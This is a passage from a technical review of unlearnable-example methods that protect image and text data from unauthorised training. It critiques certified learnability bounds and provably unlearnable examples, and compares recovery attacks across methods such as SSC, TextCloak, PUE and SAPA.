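The paper's own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), is designed to make the perturbation resemble natural image content in the early layers. While training the surrogate, SSC penalises differences between its early features for a protected image and those of a fixed reference network for the clean image. The features are compared through Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together. SSC then adjusts the perturbation to lower the surrogate's training loss, as in error-minimising noise.

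When ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, SSC reduced accuracy to 12.34%, about the same as the best older methods. When training started from ImageNet weights with the early layers frozen, accuracy was 32.96% with SSC, 46.88% with the next best method and 65.19% with error-minimising noise. SSC therefore protects the data better than the other methods in this setting, but the trainer still recovers a good deal of accuracy.

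A trainer who does their own pretraining can recover more accuracy by attaching extra classifiers to the early layers, which push those layers to carry information about the class. In the paper's tests with CIFAR-100 pretraining, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 38.27% to 47.17% with SSC, and from 57.71% to 72.04% with error-minimising noise. Giving the extra classifiers more weight raised the scores to 55.29% and 80.57%.

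Nobody appears to have compared SSC with BAIT. The SSC paper appeared two months after BAIT's but doesn't include BAIT in its comparisons. Their headline scores, 32.96% and 14.40%, come from different tests: Li and colleagues updated every layer, while the SSC experiments froze the early ones. This choice matters a great deal for methods that appear in both papers. Game-theoretic perturbations allowed scores of 23.17% when every layer was updated and 55.29% when the early ones were frozen, while the scores for Robust Unlearnable Examples fell from 74.46% to 50.42%. BAIT remained fairly effective when Li and colleagues froze single layers, but a proper comparison would run both methods with and without freezing, on the same pretrained weights.

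### Language models

Language models are usually fine-tuned from pretrained weights, and in early tests the protection survived this. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) reports that simple patterns in the training text stopped two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, from learning their tasks. When only the "World" training articles in a news dataset contained the patterns, BERT correctly classified 1.5% of test articles in that category and 93% of the others.

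Newer and larger models are harder to mislead with such patterns. In *TextCloak*'s experiments, older methods lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, by less than three points across six tasks, while TextCloak lowered it by 17.7 points. Like BAIT, TextCloak optimises against a pretrained model, but it rewrites the text, briefly fine-tunes a surrogate model on the result and rewards rewrites that damage the surrogate's performance.

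For a pretrained language model, the score before fine-tuning is a better baseline than chance. On school science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 78.7% before fine-tuning, 91.9% after fine-tuning on clean text and 37.7% after fine-tuning on text protected by TextCloak, so the protected text made the model much worse. On competition mathematics the scores were 20.7%, 38.5% and 34.5%, so the protected text still gave most of the improvement that clean text did.

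Protection for models that handle both images and text was weaker when the owner didn't know which model the trainer would use. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Gemma-3-4B correctly answered 54.5% of questions about text in photographs before fine-tuning and 83.0% after fine-tuning on clean data. After fine-tuning on data with one version of the protection, it answered 75.5% correctly, so the trainer still got about three-quarters of the gain.

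Adding clean data helped much less with TextCloak than with protected images. Even when 80% of the science questions were clean copies and only 20% were protected, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2%. With BAIT, training on the same proportions of CIFAR-10 images gave almost exactly the same accuracy as training on the clean images alone. The trainer of a language model can easily undo the damage if they used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Deleting the added weights restores the original model exactly, but also removes anything useful the model learned from the protected text.

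## Can a ceiling on the repaired accuracy be guaranteed?

A recovery attack shows only the accuracy that one procedure reached with one set of clean images. Another trainer might reach a higher accuracy with more images or a better optimiser. Before publishing the data, its owner would rather have an upper bound on the accuracy that any repair could reach.

Wang and colleagues call the ideal ceiling true learnability, the highest clean accuracy that any permitted weights can reach. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, because that would mean searching every setting of millions of weights. They instead use certified (q, η)-learnability, which they describe as the first attempt at a guarantee for unlearnable examples and as "an upper bound of clean accuracy when facing the recovery attack". The theorem behind it is sound, but it bounds the accuracy of networks with random noise added to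 their weights, and a repaired network has no such noise.

### What the certificate promises

The data owner trains a surrogate on the protected data, which gives weights $\hat\theta$. The owner then makes noisy copies of it by adding an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Some copies classify clean images slightly better than others. If $A(\theta)$ is the clean accuracy of a network with weights $\theta$, the quantile $h_q(\theta)$ is the lowest accuracy that at least a share $q$ of the noisy copies do not exceed:

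$$h_q(\theta) = \inf\{\,t : \Pr[A(\theta+\epsilon) \le t] \ge q\,\}, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and $h_q(\hat\theta)$ is 11%, at least nine in ten noisy copies of the surrogate score 11% or less.

The unauthorised trainer's weights won't be the same as the surrogate's, so the certificate lets the centre of the noise move. It covers every shift $v$ of length up to $\eta$, in any direction:

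$$h_q(\hat\theta+v) \le h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{for all } \|v\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \text{where } \bar q = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. The right-hand side, $h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta)$, is the certified (q, η)-learnability. The owner only needs to test noisy copies of the original surrogate and take a higher quantile of their accuracies, without trying any of the shifted centres.

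### Why the theorem holds

Suppose a flat boundary divides the space of possible weights, with low accuracy on one side and high accuracy on the other. The surrogate is on the low side, and so are 99.4% of its noisy copies. If the noise is normally distributed, the boundary is about 2.53 standard deviations from the surrogate. If $\sigma$ is 0.8, moving the centre a distance of 1 straight towards the boundary covers 1.25 standard deviations. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations from the new centre, and 90% of the noisy copies around that centre are still on the low side.

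Real networks don't have such a neat boundary, but the flat one is the worst case. Of all regions that contain 99.4% of the noise, a region with a flat edge loses probability fastest when the centre moves. The proof states this as a limit on how quickly the probability can change. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $\theta$ scores no more than $t$. For any shift $v$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p(\hat\theta+v)) \ge \Phi^{-1}(p(\hat\theta)) - \frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}$$

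If $t$ is the $\bar q$ quantile, $p(\hat\theta)$ is at least $\bar q$. The right-hand side is then at least $\Phi^{-1}(\bar q)-\eta/\sigma$, which equals $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ by the definition of $\bar q$. So at least a share $q$ of the copies around the shifted centre still score $t$ or less.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, because only the noise along the direction of the shift matters. This makes it usable on a network with 11 million weights.

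### How to compute the ceiling

Wang and colleagues estimate the quantile by sampling:

1. Add random noise to the surrogate's weights and measure the noisy copy's accuracy on clean test images.
2. Do this 1,000 times and sort the accuracies.
3. Calculate $\bar q$ from the chosen $q$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$.
4. Report the lowest of the sorted accuracies that is, with 99% confidence, at least as high as the true $\bar q$ quantile.

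This takes about one hour on an older graphics processor for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 26.4 hours for a hundred ImageNet classes.

Their main experiments use $q = 0.9$. With $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$,

$$\bar q = \Phi(1.2816 + 1.25) = \Phi(2.5316) \approx 0.994$$

About six in every 1,000 noisy copies should score above this quantile. To be 99% confident of reaching it, the owner has to report the highest accuracy among the 1,000 draws, because the second highest gives only about 97.7% confidence.

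For a larger $\eta$, even the highest draw may not be enough. The probability that all 1,000 draws fall below the true quantile is $\bar q^{\,1000}$, which must be no more than 1%:

$$\bar q^{\,1000} \le 0.01 \;\Rightarrow\; \bar q \le 0.9954 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma} \le 2.605 - 1.282 \approx 1.32$$

Beyond a radius of about 1.32σ, the method abstains and gives no ceiling. The published results follow this rule exactly.

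| Noise σ | Calculated limit on η | Largest η with a published ceiling | Next η tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.10 | 0.15, abstained |
| 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.30, abstained |
| 0.3 | 0.397 | 0.35 | 0.40, abstained |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.50 | 0.55, abstained |
| 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.65 | 0.70, abstained |
| 0.6 | 0.794 | 0.75 | 0.80, abstained |
| 0.7 | 0.926 | 0.90 | 0.95, abstained |
| 0.8 | 1.059 | 1.00 | – |

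*Limits for q = 0.9, 1,000 draws and 99% confidence, next to the results that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.*

An owner who wants to cover a larger radius can accept a lower $q$, take more draws or add more noise. With $q = 0.5$ the limit rises to about 2.6σ, but the ceiling then holds for only half of the noisy copies. Taking more draws extends the radius slowly, since doubling $\eta$ from 1 to 2 at $\sigma = 0.8$ would take about 59,000 draws instead of 1,000. The radius grows in proportion to the noise, but the surrogate must still work with the noise added. Wang and colleagues trained surrogates with noise of up to 0.25 on each weight, but at 0.3 training did not converge in a reasonable time.

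The ceiling also depends on the test images. An owner who can't use the trainer's test set can sample images of the same kind and add a margin for sampling error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of test images, $n$ the number of draws and $\beta$ the accepted probability of error. With 5,000 images, 1,000 draws and $\beta = 0.01$, this comes to about 3.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues put it at 5 points, apparently because their worked example leaves out the 2 in front of $N$. Either margin is larger than most of the differences between perturbations in their results.

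### A ceiling for noisy networks

Suppose a trainer repairs the surrogate by moving its weights a distance of 1 in the best possible direction. The theorem allows for this shift, but it then adds noise to the repaired network before measuring its accuracy. The length of that noise across 11 million weights is about

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 2{,}650$$

The ceiling therefore applies to a repair of length 1 followed by a random change 2,650 times as long. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the random change is shorter, about 829, but it still typically moves each weight by more than ten times the starting size of weights in a ResNet-18's large layers. A trainer who wanted an accurate network would not add this noise.

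The method adapts randomized smoothing, a technique that makes classifiers provably resistant to small changes in their input. In randomized smoothing, the person running the classifier adds noise and takes a majority vote over the results, so the guarantee covers the classifier in use. With unlearnable examples, the guarantee would cover the classifier in use only if the unauthorised trainer added the noise.

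Even a thousand draws give almost no information about the weights close to the surrogate. Suppose every network within a distance of 10 from the surrogate classified clean images perfectly. With $\sigma = 0.8$, the probability of a single draw landing in that region would be less than $10^{-24{,}000{,}000}$. The sampling would miss the region, so the certificate could still come out near 10%.

Wang and colleagues varied the noise in their published ablation tests. For one CIFAR-10 surrogate at a radius of 0.1, the ceiling was 17.26% with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10.61% with $\sigma = 1$. The ceiling fell because more noise damaged the network more. The surrogate, the data and the radius were the same, so the lower figure can't be a limit on the accuracy that weights in that neighbourhood can reach.

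### What happens when someone repairs the surrogate

For a surrogate trained on error-minimising noise, the published ceiling on CIFAR-10 is 9.02% at $\eta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$. This is below the 10% that guessing would score because Wang and colleagues subtracted 4.72 points from it. They added or subtracted a constant for each surrogate to give them all the same starting accuracy, so that they could compare how far each ceiling rises above its own surrogate's accuracy.

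The next table removes the adjustments. PUE are the perturbations that Wang and colleagues optimised to lower certified learnability.

| Perturbation and surrogate | Surrogate without noise | Ceiling, η = 0.1 | Ceiling, η = 0.5 | Ceiling, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, ordinary surrogate | 14.68% | 10.58% | 11.72% | 13.74% |
| Error-minimising, surrogate trained with weight noise | 9.96% | 10.68% | 11.52% | 15.17% |
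| PUE, surrogate trained with weight noise | 10.64% | 10.78% | 11.78% | 14.40% |

*CIFAR-10 results with q = 0.9 and σ = 0.8, calculated from the ceilings and adjustments that Wang and colleagues report.*

The ordinary surrogate scores 14.68% before anyone changes its weights, which is above its own ceiling at all three radii. An attack that changed nothing would therefore already exceed the ceiling, which contradicts the claim that the ceiling also limits the recovery attack. The score doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns noisy copies.

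An attack that does change the weights recovers much more accuracy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this surrogate on 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, which raised its accuracy from below 15% to nearly 60% within a radius of 2. Fine-tuning it on the test images raised its accuracy to more than 85%. They published no ceiling for a radius of 2, so these results can't be compared directly with the 13.74% ceiling at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on the test images raised a similar surrogate's accuracy from 1.03% to 13.69%, while its published ceiling at a radius of 1 was 0.70%.

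By contrast, fine-tuning the PUE surrogate on clean training images raised its accuracy from 10.68% to only 12.98%, and even fitting it to the test images raised it to only 15.31%. These figures are close to the certified value, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the ceiling is tight. But this surrogate resists small repairs because it was trained with weight noise, which an unauthorised trainer would have no reason to use. The recovery attack raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on PUE to 72.37%.

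The gap between certified and true learnability points to the same weakness. Wang and colleagues define this gap as true learnability minus the certified value and say it lies between 0 and 1, so true learnability is at least as high as the certified value. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues write that the certification may be loose, "significantly underestimating achievable utility". A loose upper bound would normally overestimate utility, so if the certified value underestimates it, that value isn't an upper bound on what a trainer can achieve.

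### Does the certificate cover separate training runs?

The certificate might still be useful if it covered the networks produced by ordinary training on the protected data. Wang and colleagues argue that it does, citing the ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks, whose corresponding weights differed by a standard deviation of about 0.01. They say that with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\eta = 1$, the certified set has plenty of probability within 0.5 of each surrogate weight, so it can cover the results of separate runs.

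This looks at each weight by itself, while the theorem deals with the length of the whole change. Wang and colleagues don't give the lengths, but they follow from the number of weights:

| Change to an 11-million-weight network | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Largest shift in the published ceilings (η) | 1 |
| Distance between two ordinary training runs (0.01 per weight) | 33 |
| Noise with σ = 0.25 | 829 |
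| Noise with σ = 0.8 | 2,650 |

In so many dimensions, the length of the noise hardly varies. With $\sigma = 0.25$, practically every noisy copy is between 828 and 831 away from the surrogate. If an ordinary training run ended about 33 away, it would be far closer than any noisy copy, and sampling would never produce a network like it. It would also be outside the permitted shift. Covering a shift of 33 at $\sigma = 0.8$ would require a number of draws with roughly 400 digits.

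No published certificate covers the settings in their argument, either. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the limit on $\eta$ is 0.33, and raising that limit to 1 would take about 72 million draws instead of 1,000.

The per-weight argument would also cover highly accurate networks. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 scores about 95%, and its weights are probably also within 0.5 of the surrogate's. A normal distribution gives some probability to every possible set of weights, including those that give high accuracy, so being somewhere in the distribution doesn't limit a network's accuracy.

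The ten networks were compared with one another but not with the surrogate. Their distance from the surrogate could be much larger than 33, because only the surrogate was trained with heavy noise. That distance would be easy to measure.

A trainer who uses other training methods can end up far outside the certificate. When Wang and colleagues used adversarial training on PUE-protected CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 85.03%, slightly above the 84.97% that the same method reached on clean data. The certified ceiling for the PUE surrogate, which had the same architecture, was about 14% at $\eta = 1$. The trainer needed no clean images. Wang and colleagues accept that certificates would need to cover a wider range of weights to handle techniques such as adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody knows how to make an unauthorised trainer's network converge to the certified weights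 without controlling the training.

The guarantee does not cover a different architecture. A ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 have different numbers of weights, so the distance that $\eta$ limits is not defined between them. An owner would need a separate certificate for each architecture a trainer might choose. Wang and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 on PUE-protected CIFAR-10 and concluded that the ResNet-18 surrogate gave tighter results. Without the adjustment, though, the two ceilings at a radius of 0.3 are almost the same, 13.23% and 13.20%.

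### Can the ceilings rank perturbations?

Even without a guarantee for real trainers, the ceilings might help an owner choose between perturbations. Wang and colleagues tested this by training noise-tolerant surrogates on finished CIFAR-10 datasets. At $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, the published ceilings were 13.43% for PUE, 13.65% for OPS (the one-pixel method) and 14.33% for error-minimising noise. Without the adjustments, they are 13.43%, 13.93% and 13.39%, so error-minimising noise goes from having the highest ceiling to having the lowest.

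In the recovery attack, ordinary classifiers trained on error-minimising noise recovered the most, followed by those trained on PUE and then OPS. The published ceilings are also highest for error-minimising noise, but they are higher for OPS than for PUE. The unadjusted ceilings reverse the whole recovery order, but they differ by only about half a point, so the reversal may mean nothing.

Chance also has a large effect at the biggest radii, where the ceiling is the accuracy of a single noisy copy. For one surrogate trained on error-minimising noise, the ceiling was 13.72% at a radius of 0.95 and 15.17% at 1. Both figures probably come from the same draws. The ceiling is the accuracy of the second-best copy at 0.95 and of the best copy at 1, so one unusually accurate copy accounts for the jump. The adjusted PUE ceiling at a radius of 1 is also 13.72%, so PUE's apparent advantage of 1.45 points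 there depends on that copy. Repeating the sampling with new noise would show how stable such differences are.

A useful control would be to certify an ordinary network trained on unprotected CIFAR-10. If heavy noise also reduced this network's accuracy to near chance, it would get a low ceiling even though its data are fully learnable. Comparing it with a noise-tolerant network trained on the same clean data would show how much of the ceiling comes from the surrogate's training and how much from the data.

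The method can handle other kinds of data because it needs only a model's weights and a score. Wang and colleagues tried it on a protected set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, using a small language network as the surrogate. The surrogate scored 52%, close to chance for two classes, and the ceiling at $\eta = 1$ was 61%.

### The two theorems of 2026

Zhang and colleagues extend the certificate from unlearnable examples to machine unlearning. Their first theorem replaces clean accuracy with any performance measure on any target dataset, such as accuracy on data a model should have forgotten. A low ceiling would mean the forgotten knowledge is hard to restore by changing the weights, which they call a greater depth of "dememorization". They give no worked example with the theorem.

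The upper half of this theorem is the earlier result, with the same limitation to noisy networks. The new part is a lower bound, which uses the quantile

$$\underline{q} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

According to the theorem, a randomly drawn network scores at least this well with probability $q$ or more. As printed, this can't be right. With $q = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, $\underline{q}$ is about 0.51, so the lower bound is roughly the median accuracy of the noisy copies. Then 90% of copies would have to score at or above roughly the median, even when the centre hasn't moved. The mathematics does support a lower bound on the 90th percentile of the shifted copies. A bound that held for 90% of individual copies would have to use a much lower quantile, about 0.006 in this example.

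The second theorem is meant to save work. Certified unlearning methods change a trained model so that its weights are provably hard to tell apart from those of a model retrained without the chosen data. More precisely, for any set of possible weights $S$, two procedures that produce random weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are $(\varepsilon, \zeta)$-indistinguishable if

$$\Pr[\theta \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta' \in S] + \zeta$$

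and the same holds with $\theta$ and $\theta'$ exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ mean that the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution. Each run gives different weights, and certifying every resulting model separately would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore certify one reference model $\hat\theta$ and transfer its bounds to the others.

Let $r$ be the probability that one procedure produces weights within $\eta$ of the reference. By the definition above, the other procedure does so with probability at least

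$$e^{-\varepsilon}(r-\zeta)$$

When it does, the reference model's bounds apply to the noisy copies of the new model. If $r$ is 0.95, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\zeta$ is negligible, the bounds transfer with a probability of at least 35%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 instead, the probability is at least 86%.

The proof supports a slightly weaker result than the theorem states. The theorem allows the new model's weights to be up to $\eta$ from the reference, and then to shift by up to $\eta$ again. The total shift can therefore be $2\eta$, but the bounds allow for only $\eta$. The proof covers noise centred on the new model, without the second shift. For $q = 0.9$ and $\eta/\sigma = 1.25$, a total shift of $2\eta$ could reduce the guaranteed share of copies under the ceiling from 90% to 51%. One simple correction is to calculate the ceiling for $2\eta$, which at these settings takes the 59,000 draws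 mentioned earlier. Another is to require the two distances to add up to no more than $\eta$, which leaves less room for a later repair.

A bigger practical obstacle is the value of $r$. Two ordinary training runs end about 33 apart, and the largest radius with a published ceiling is 1, so $r$ would be practically zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Runs that start from the same weights might end closer together, but certified unlearning for deep networks usually adds random noise during fine-tuning. If the final weights of an 11-million-weight network vary by just 0.001 each, a typical run ends about 3.3 from the average, more than three times the radius of 1.

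## Can data be protected so that trained weights resist repair?

A data owner can't change the trainer's network, so any resistance to repair has to come from the perturbation. Wang and colleagues designed provably unlearnable examples (PUE) so that both the classifier trained on them and classifiers with similar weights would have low clean accuracy.

### Making PUE

Error-minimising noise makes the images easy for a surrogate with one exact set of weights. The resulting pattern may depend on quirks of those weights. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues disturb the surrogate's weights at random while it trains and while they optimise the perturbations:

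$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta+\epsilon}(x+\delta),y)\Big], \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma'^2 I)$$

This is the objective for error-minimising noise except for $\epsilon$, which means that a pattern keeps the loss low only if many different versions of the surrogate can use it.

On CIFAR-10, the procedure works like this:

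1. Take a batch of protected images, add random noise to all the surrogate's weights, and measure the loss. Average the loss over 100 draws of the noise and use the gradient to update the undisturbed weights.
2. Do this several times with the same batch, raising the noise's standard deviation in steps of 0.05 until it reaches 0.25.
3. After ten batches, hold the weights fixed and turn to the perturbations. Add up the loss over the same range of noise levels, then move each value in a class's perturbation by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. Clip any value that exceeds the 8/255 budget.
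4. Go back to the first step unless the surrogate now mislabels fewer than 10% of the protected images.

The method adds weight noise only after the surrogate's error on the protected images falls below 50%, because adding it earlier makes training unstable. With the noise, each batch takes about 500 passes through the network instead of the usual one. Making PUE for CIFAR-10 took 39.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 15 minutes when the noise stopped at 0.05. Wang and colleagues used class-wise perturbations throughout, because surrogates trained with sample-wise ones did not converge well.

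### Do the data resist repair, or only the surrogate?

Wang and colleagues ran the recovery attack on the surrogates and on classifiers that they trained normally on the finished data. All the attacks used 20% of the clean training set.

| Network | Weight noise during training | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE surrogate | Yes | 10.68% | 12.98% |
| Error-minimising surrogate | No | below 15% | nearly 60% |
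| Ordinary classifier trained on PUE | No | 11.62% | 72.37% |
| Ordinary classifier trained on error-minimising noise | No | 11.89% | 78.55% |

*Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18, as reported by Wang and colleagues.*

For an ordinary classifier, which is what an unauthorised trainer would have, repaired accuracy is about 6 points lower with PUE than with error-minimising noise. On CIFAR-100 the difference is about 11 points, with 32.19% for PUE and 43.01% for error-minimising noise. PUE therefore seem to make repair somewhat harder, but Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each case, so it's unclear how much the results vary between runs.

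The 59-point gap between the two PUE networks must come from how they were trained, since both learned from the same kind of protected data. Weight noise is the most likely cause, but the surrogates also trained without random crops or flips and while the perturbations were still changing. These other differences may explain why the error-minimising surrogate, which had no weight noise, recovered about 19 points less than its ordinary counterpart. A loss of that size would still leave a large part of the 59-point gap attributable to weight noise.

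Some arithmetic shows why it could be so large. An evenly spread repair of length 1 can shift the output of a unit in the last block of ResNet-18 by at most about 1.4, which is the usual size of that output. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on each of the unit's 4,608 weights shifts it by about $0.25 \times \sqrt{4{,}608}$, or 17. To get a usable signal through this noise, the surrogate has to learn much larger weights or spread the same information over many units. A repair that would greatly change an ordinary unit's output therefore has much less effect than the noise the surrogate has learned to withstand.

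If this is right, the surrogate might recover well with a larger radius. Wang and colleagues tested radii only up to 2, which is small compared with the noise of length about 829 used to train the network. A trainer who owned such a network could move its weights any distance.

The missing comparison is a repair test on a network trained with weight noise on ordinary error-minimising data. Wang and colleagues already have such a network, along with noise-tolerant surrogates for PUE and OPS, from their certification tests, but they report no repairs of these networks. The resistance would come from the training if all of them stalled near 13%, and from the data if only the PUE network did. The reverse test would train a surrogate on PUE with the same settings but no weight noise.

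A further test could show which part of the construction produces the 6-point advantage in ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues made an intermediate version, PUE-B, by adding noise to the weights while training the surrogate but not while optimising the perturbations. They certified the PUE-B surrogate but report no recovery attack on it or on ordinary classifiers trained on PUE-B data. If those classifiers recovered to about 72%, the advantage would come from the noise-tolerant surrogate, and the owner could skip the noise when optimising the perturbations.

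Even a perturbation that made the weights impossible to repair would have limited value against a trainer with plenty of clean data, who could train a new network instead. Resistance to repair matters more when the trainer has too few clean images to train a new network, or when the poisoned network contains something worth keeping.

### Where the 54.4% comes from

Wang and colleagues' main claim is that PUE reduce test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to 54.4% when the classifier's weights are uncertain. This figure is the largest gap at any radius between the "best possible" curves for PUE and OPS. Both curves come from fine-tuning on the test images.

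The figure therefore mostly reflects how easily each network memorises those images. When the repair used clean training images, as a real trainer's repair would, OPS resisted it better than PUE did.

The other headline figure, an 18.9% reduction in certified learnability on ImageNet, is hard to reconcile with the published ceilings. The largest relative reduction in the ImageNet tables is about 11%, and both ceilings in that comparison are roughly 2%, where chance is 1%.

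### How PUE fare with other networks and training methods

In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues found that PUE protected small amounts of data well before any repair. ResNet-18 trained on only a fifth of the images from a hundred ImageNet classes reached 14.52% accuracy with PUE, compared with 47.26% with class-wise error-minimising noise. This may be because a pattern that many perturbed surrogates can recognise is easier for a new network to learn from few examples.

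The benefit did not extend to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, which scored roughly 75% after training on CIFAR-10 protected with PUE, almost as high as its 77.57% on clean data. The same network scored only 23.41% when the data was protected with class-wise error-minimising noise. Randomly changing the weights of a ResNet-18 does not change its architecture, so a perturbation that works across all the resulting networks can still depend on features of convolutional networks that a transformer lacks.

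In Wang and colleagues' tests, PUE were also weaker than error-minimising noise against two common forms of augmentation. With MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, a ResNet-18 reached 24.66% accuracy on PUE and 17.79% on error-minimising noise. With Fast AutoAugment, which searches for combinations of image changes, it reached 35.33% and 22.71%.

### Preparing for the worst change to the weights

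Random noise simulates a repair poorly because a repair follows the gradient. The weight noise in PUE is large in total, but its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of only about 0.25. A repair that moves the weights a distance of 1 in a useful direction is therefore four standard deviations from the centre of the noise. Only about three random draws in 100,000 would go that far in the same direction.

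He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, look for the most harmful change instead of a random one. Their method, SAPA, is meant to keep poisoned data effective when the trainer's starting weights, training algorithm or architecture differ from the surrogate's. It optimises the perturbations against the worst case among networks close to the surrogate, where "worst" means that the poisoning works least well. For error-minimising noise, this amounts to

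$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta}\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

where $v$ is the change to the weights and $\rho$ is its largest permitted length. For a small $\rho$, a single gradient gives a good approximation to the worst change:

$$v \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\|_2}$$

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around the surrogate's current weights, and the owner looks for perturbations that keep it low. To find them, the owner moves the weights by $v$, adjusts the perturbations to lower the loss there, and then recalculates $v$ from the new gradient.

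This is not quite a defence against repair, because the formula measures the loss on protected images. The worst change is therefore the one that most damages the network's ability to use the shortcut, whereas someone repairing a network wants a change that lowers the loss on clean images. The shortcut can survive such a repair, and the loss on protected images then stays near zero throughout. PUE have the same weakness, because their objective also averages the loss on protected images.

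An objective aimed at repair would use the clean loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{\|v\|_2\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta(\delta)+v}(x),y)\big]$$

Here $\theta(\delta)$ denotes the weights after training on the protected data. The inner minimisation finds the best repair within radius $\eta$, and the owner chooses perturbations that make even this repair bad. Without the limit $\eta$, the best repair would simply be a network trained on clean data, whatever the perturbation. Wang and colleagues state much the same goal in terms of accuracy, as minimising true learnability, but then replace it with an objective they can optimise. Solving the original problem exactly would mean simulating the full training and repair for every update to the perturbations. An approximation that takes less computation could simulate a few steps of each, much as BAIT simulates a step of fine-tuning.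 No published method appears to do this, although the owner has the clean images it would need.

How well SAPA resists repair in practice is an open question. He et al. varied the share of poisoned data, the training method and the architecture, but did not fine-tune the poisoned networks on clean images. The six methods that Zhang et al. repaired in *SoK* did not include SAPA, and nobody else appears to have run a recovery attack on it.

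Wang and colleagues object that SAPA's weight changes depend on a particular model and dataset, and may not work if the trainer uses a different loss function. They don't test this. They also suggest combining the two approaches by using worst-case weight changes to train better surrogates for PUE. A useful experiment would be to make error-minimising noise, PUE and SAPA perturbations with the same perturbation budget, train ordinary classifiers on each, and repair them with the same clean images.

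### Raising the Bayes error

The Bayes-error method of Zhang and colleagues comes with a guarantee about the data instead of the weights. The Bayes error, which even an ideal classifier can't avoid, is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\big]$$

If 60% of the images that look a certain way are ships and 40% are horses, the best possible answer is "ship", which is wrong 40% of the time.

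Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so the method estimates them from the training set. Every other image votes for its own label, and similar images get more weight:

$$\hat p(y=c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}[y_j=c]\;s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}, \qquad s(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

For CIFAR-10, the distances are between ResNet-18 features. Gradient ascent on the pixels raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.65% to 24.53%.

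The theorem guarantees only that the procedure does not lower the estimate if the steps are small enough. The proof also assumes that the gradient of the estimate changes smoothly. This assumption fails wherever two classes tie for the highest probability, and the method pushes images towards such ties. The measured increase in the estimate shows that the procedure works anyway, but the theorem adds little to that evidence.

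A higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the true Bayes error is higher. People can still tell a ship from a horse in the perturbed images, so a good enough classifier should be able to do so too. The overlap is in the features of one ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the number of images grows, but their error bound contains the term $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^d}$, where $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of features. With 512 features, halving $\sigma$ multiplies this term by $2^{256}$, so 50,000 images are far too few for the bound to be useful.

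The accuracy results also suggest that something besides irreducible error lowers accuracy. A Bayes error of 24.53% would allow an accuracy of about 75% on images like the protected ones, but a ResNet-18 trained on the fully protected set scored only 28.12% on clean images. Much of that drop probably comes from the mismatch between protected and clean images, as with other perturbations.

The method's clearest advantage is on mixed data. Adding a protected half to the clean half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%, while adding a half protected with error-minimising noise raised it slightly. The theory extends to this case because the estimate for the whole mixture still can't fall when some of the images are fixed. Adversarial training on the fully protected set reached 74.5% accuracy, so the perturbations kept some effect, whereas PUE's perturbations lost theirs.

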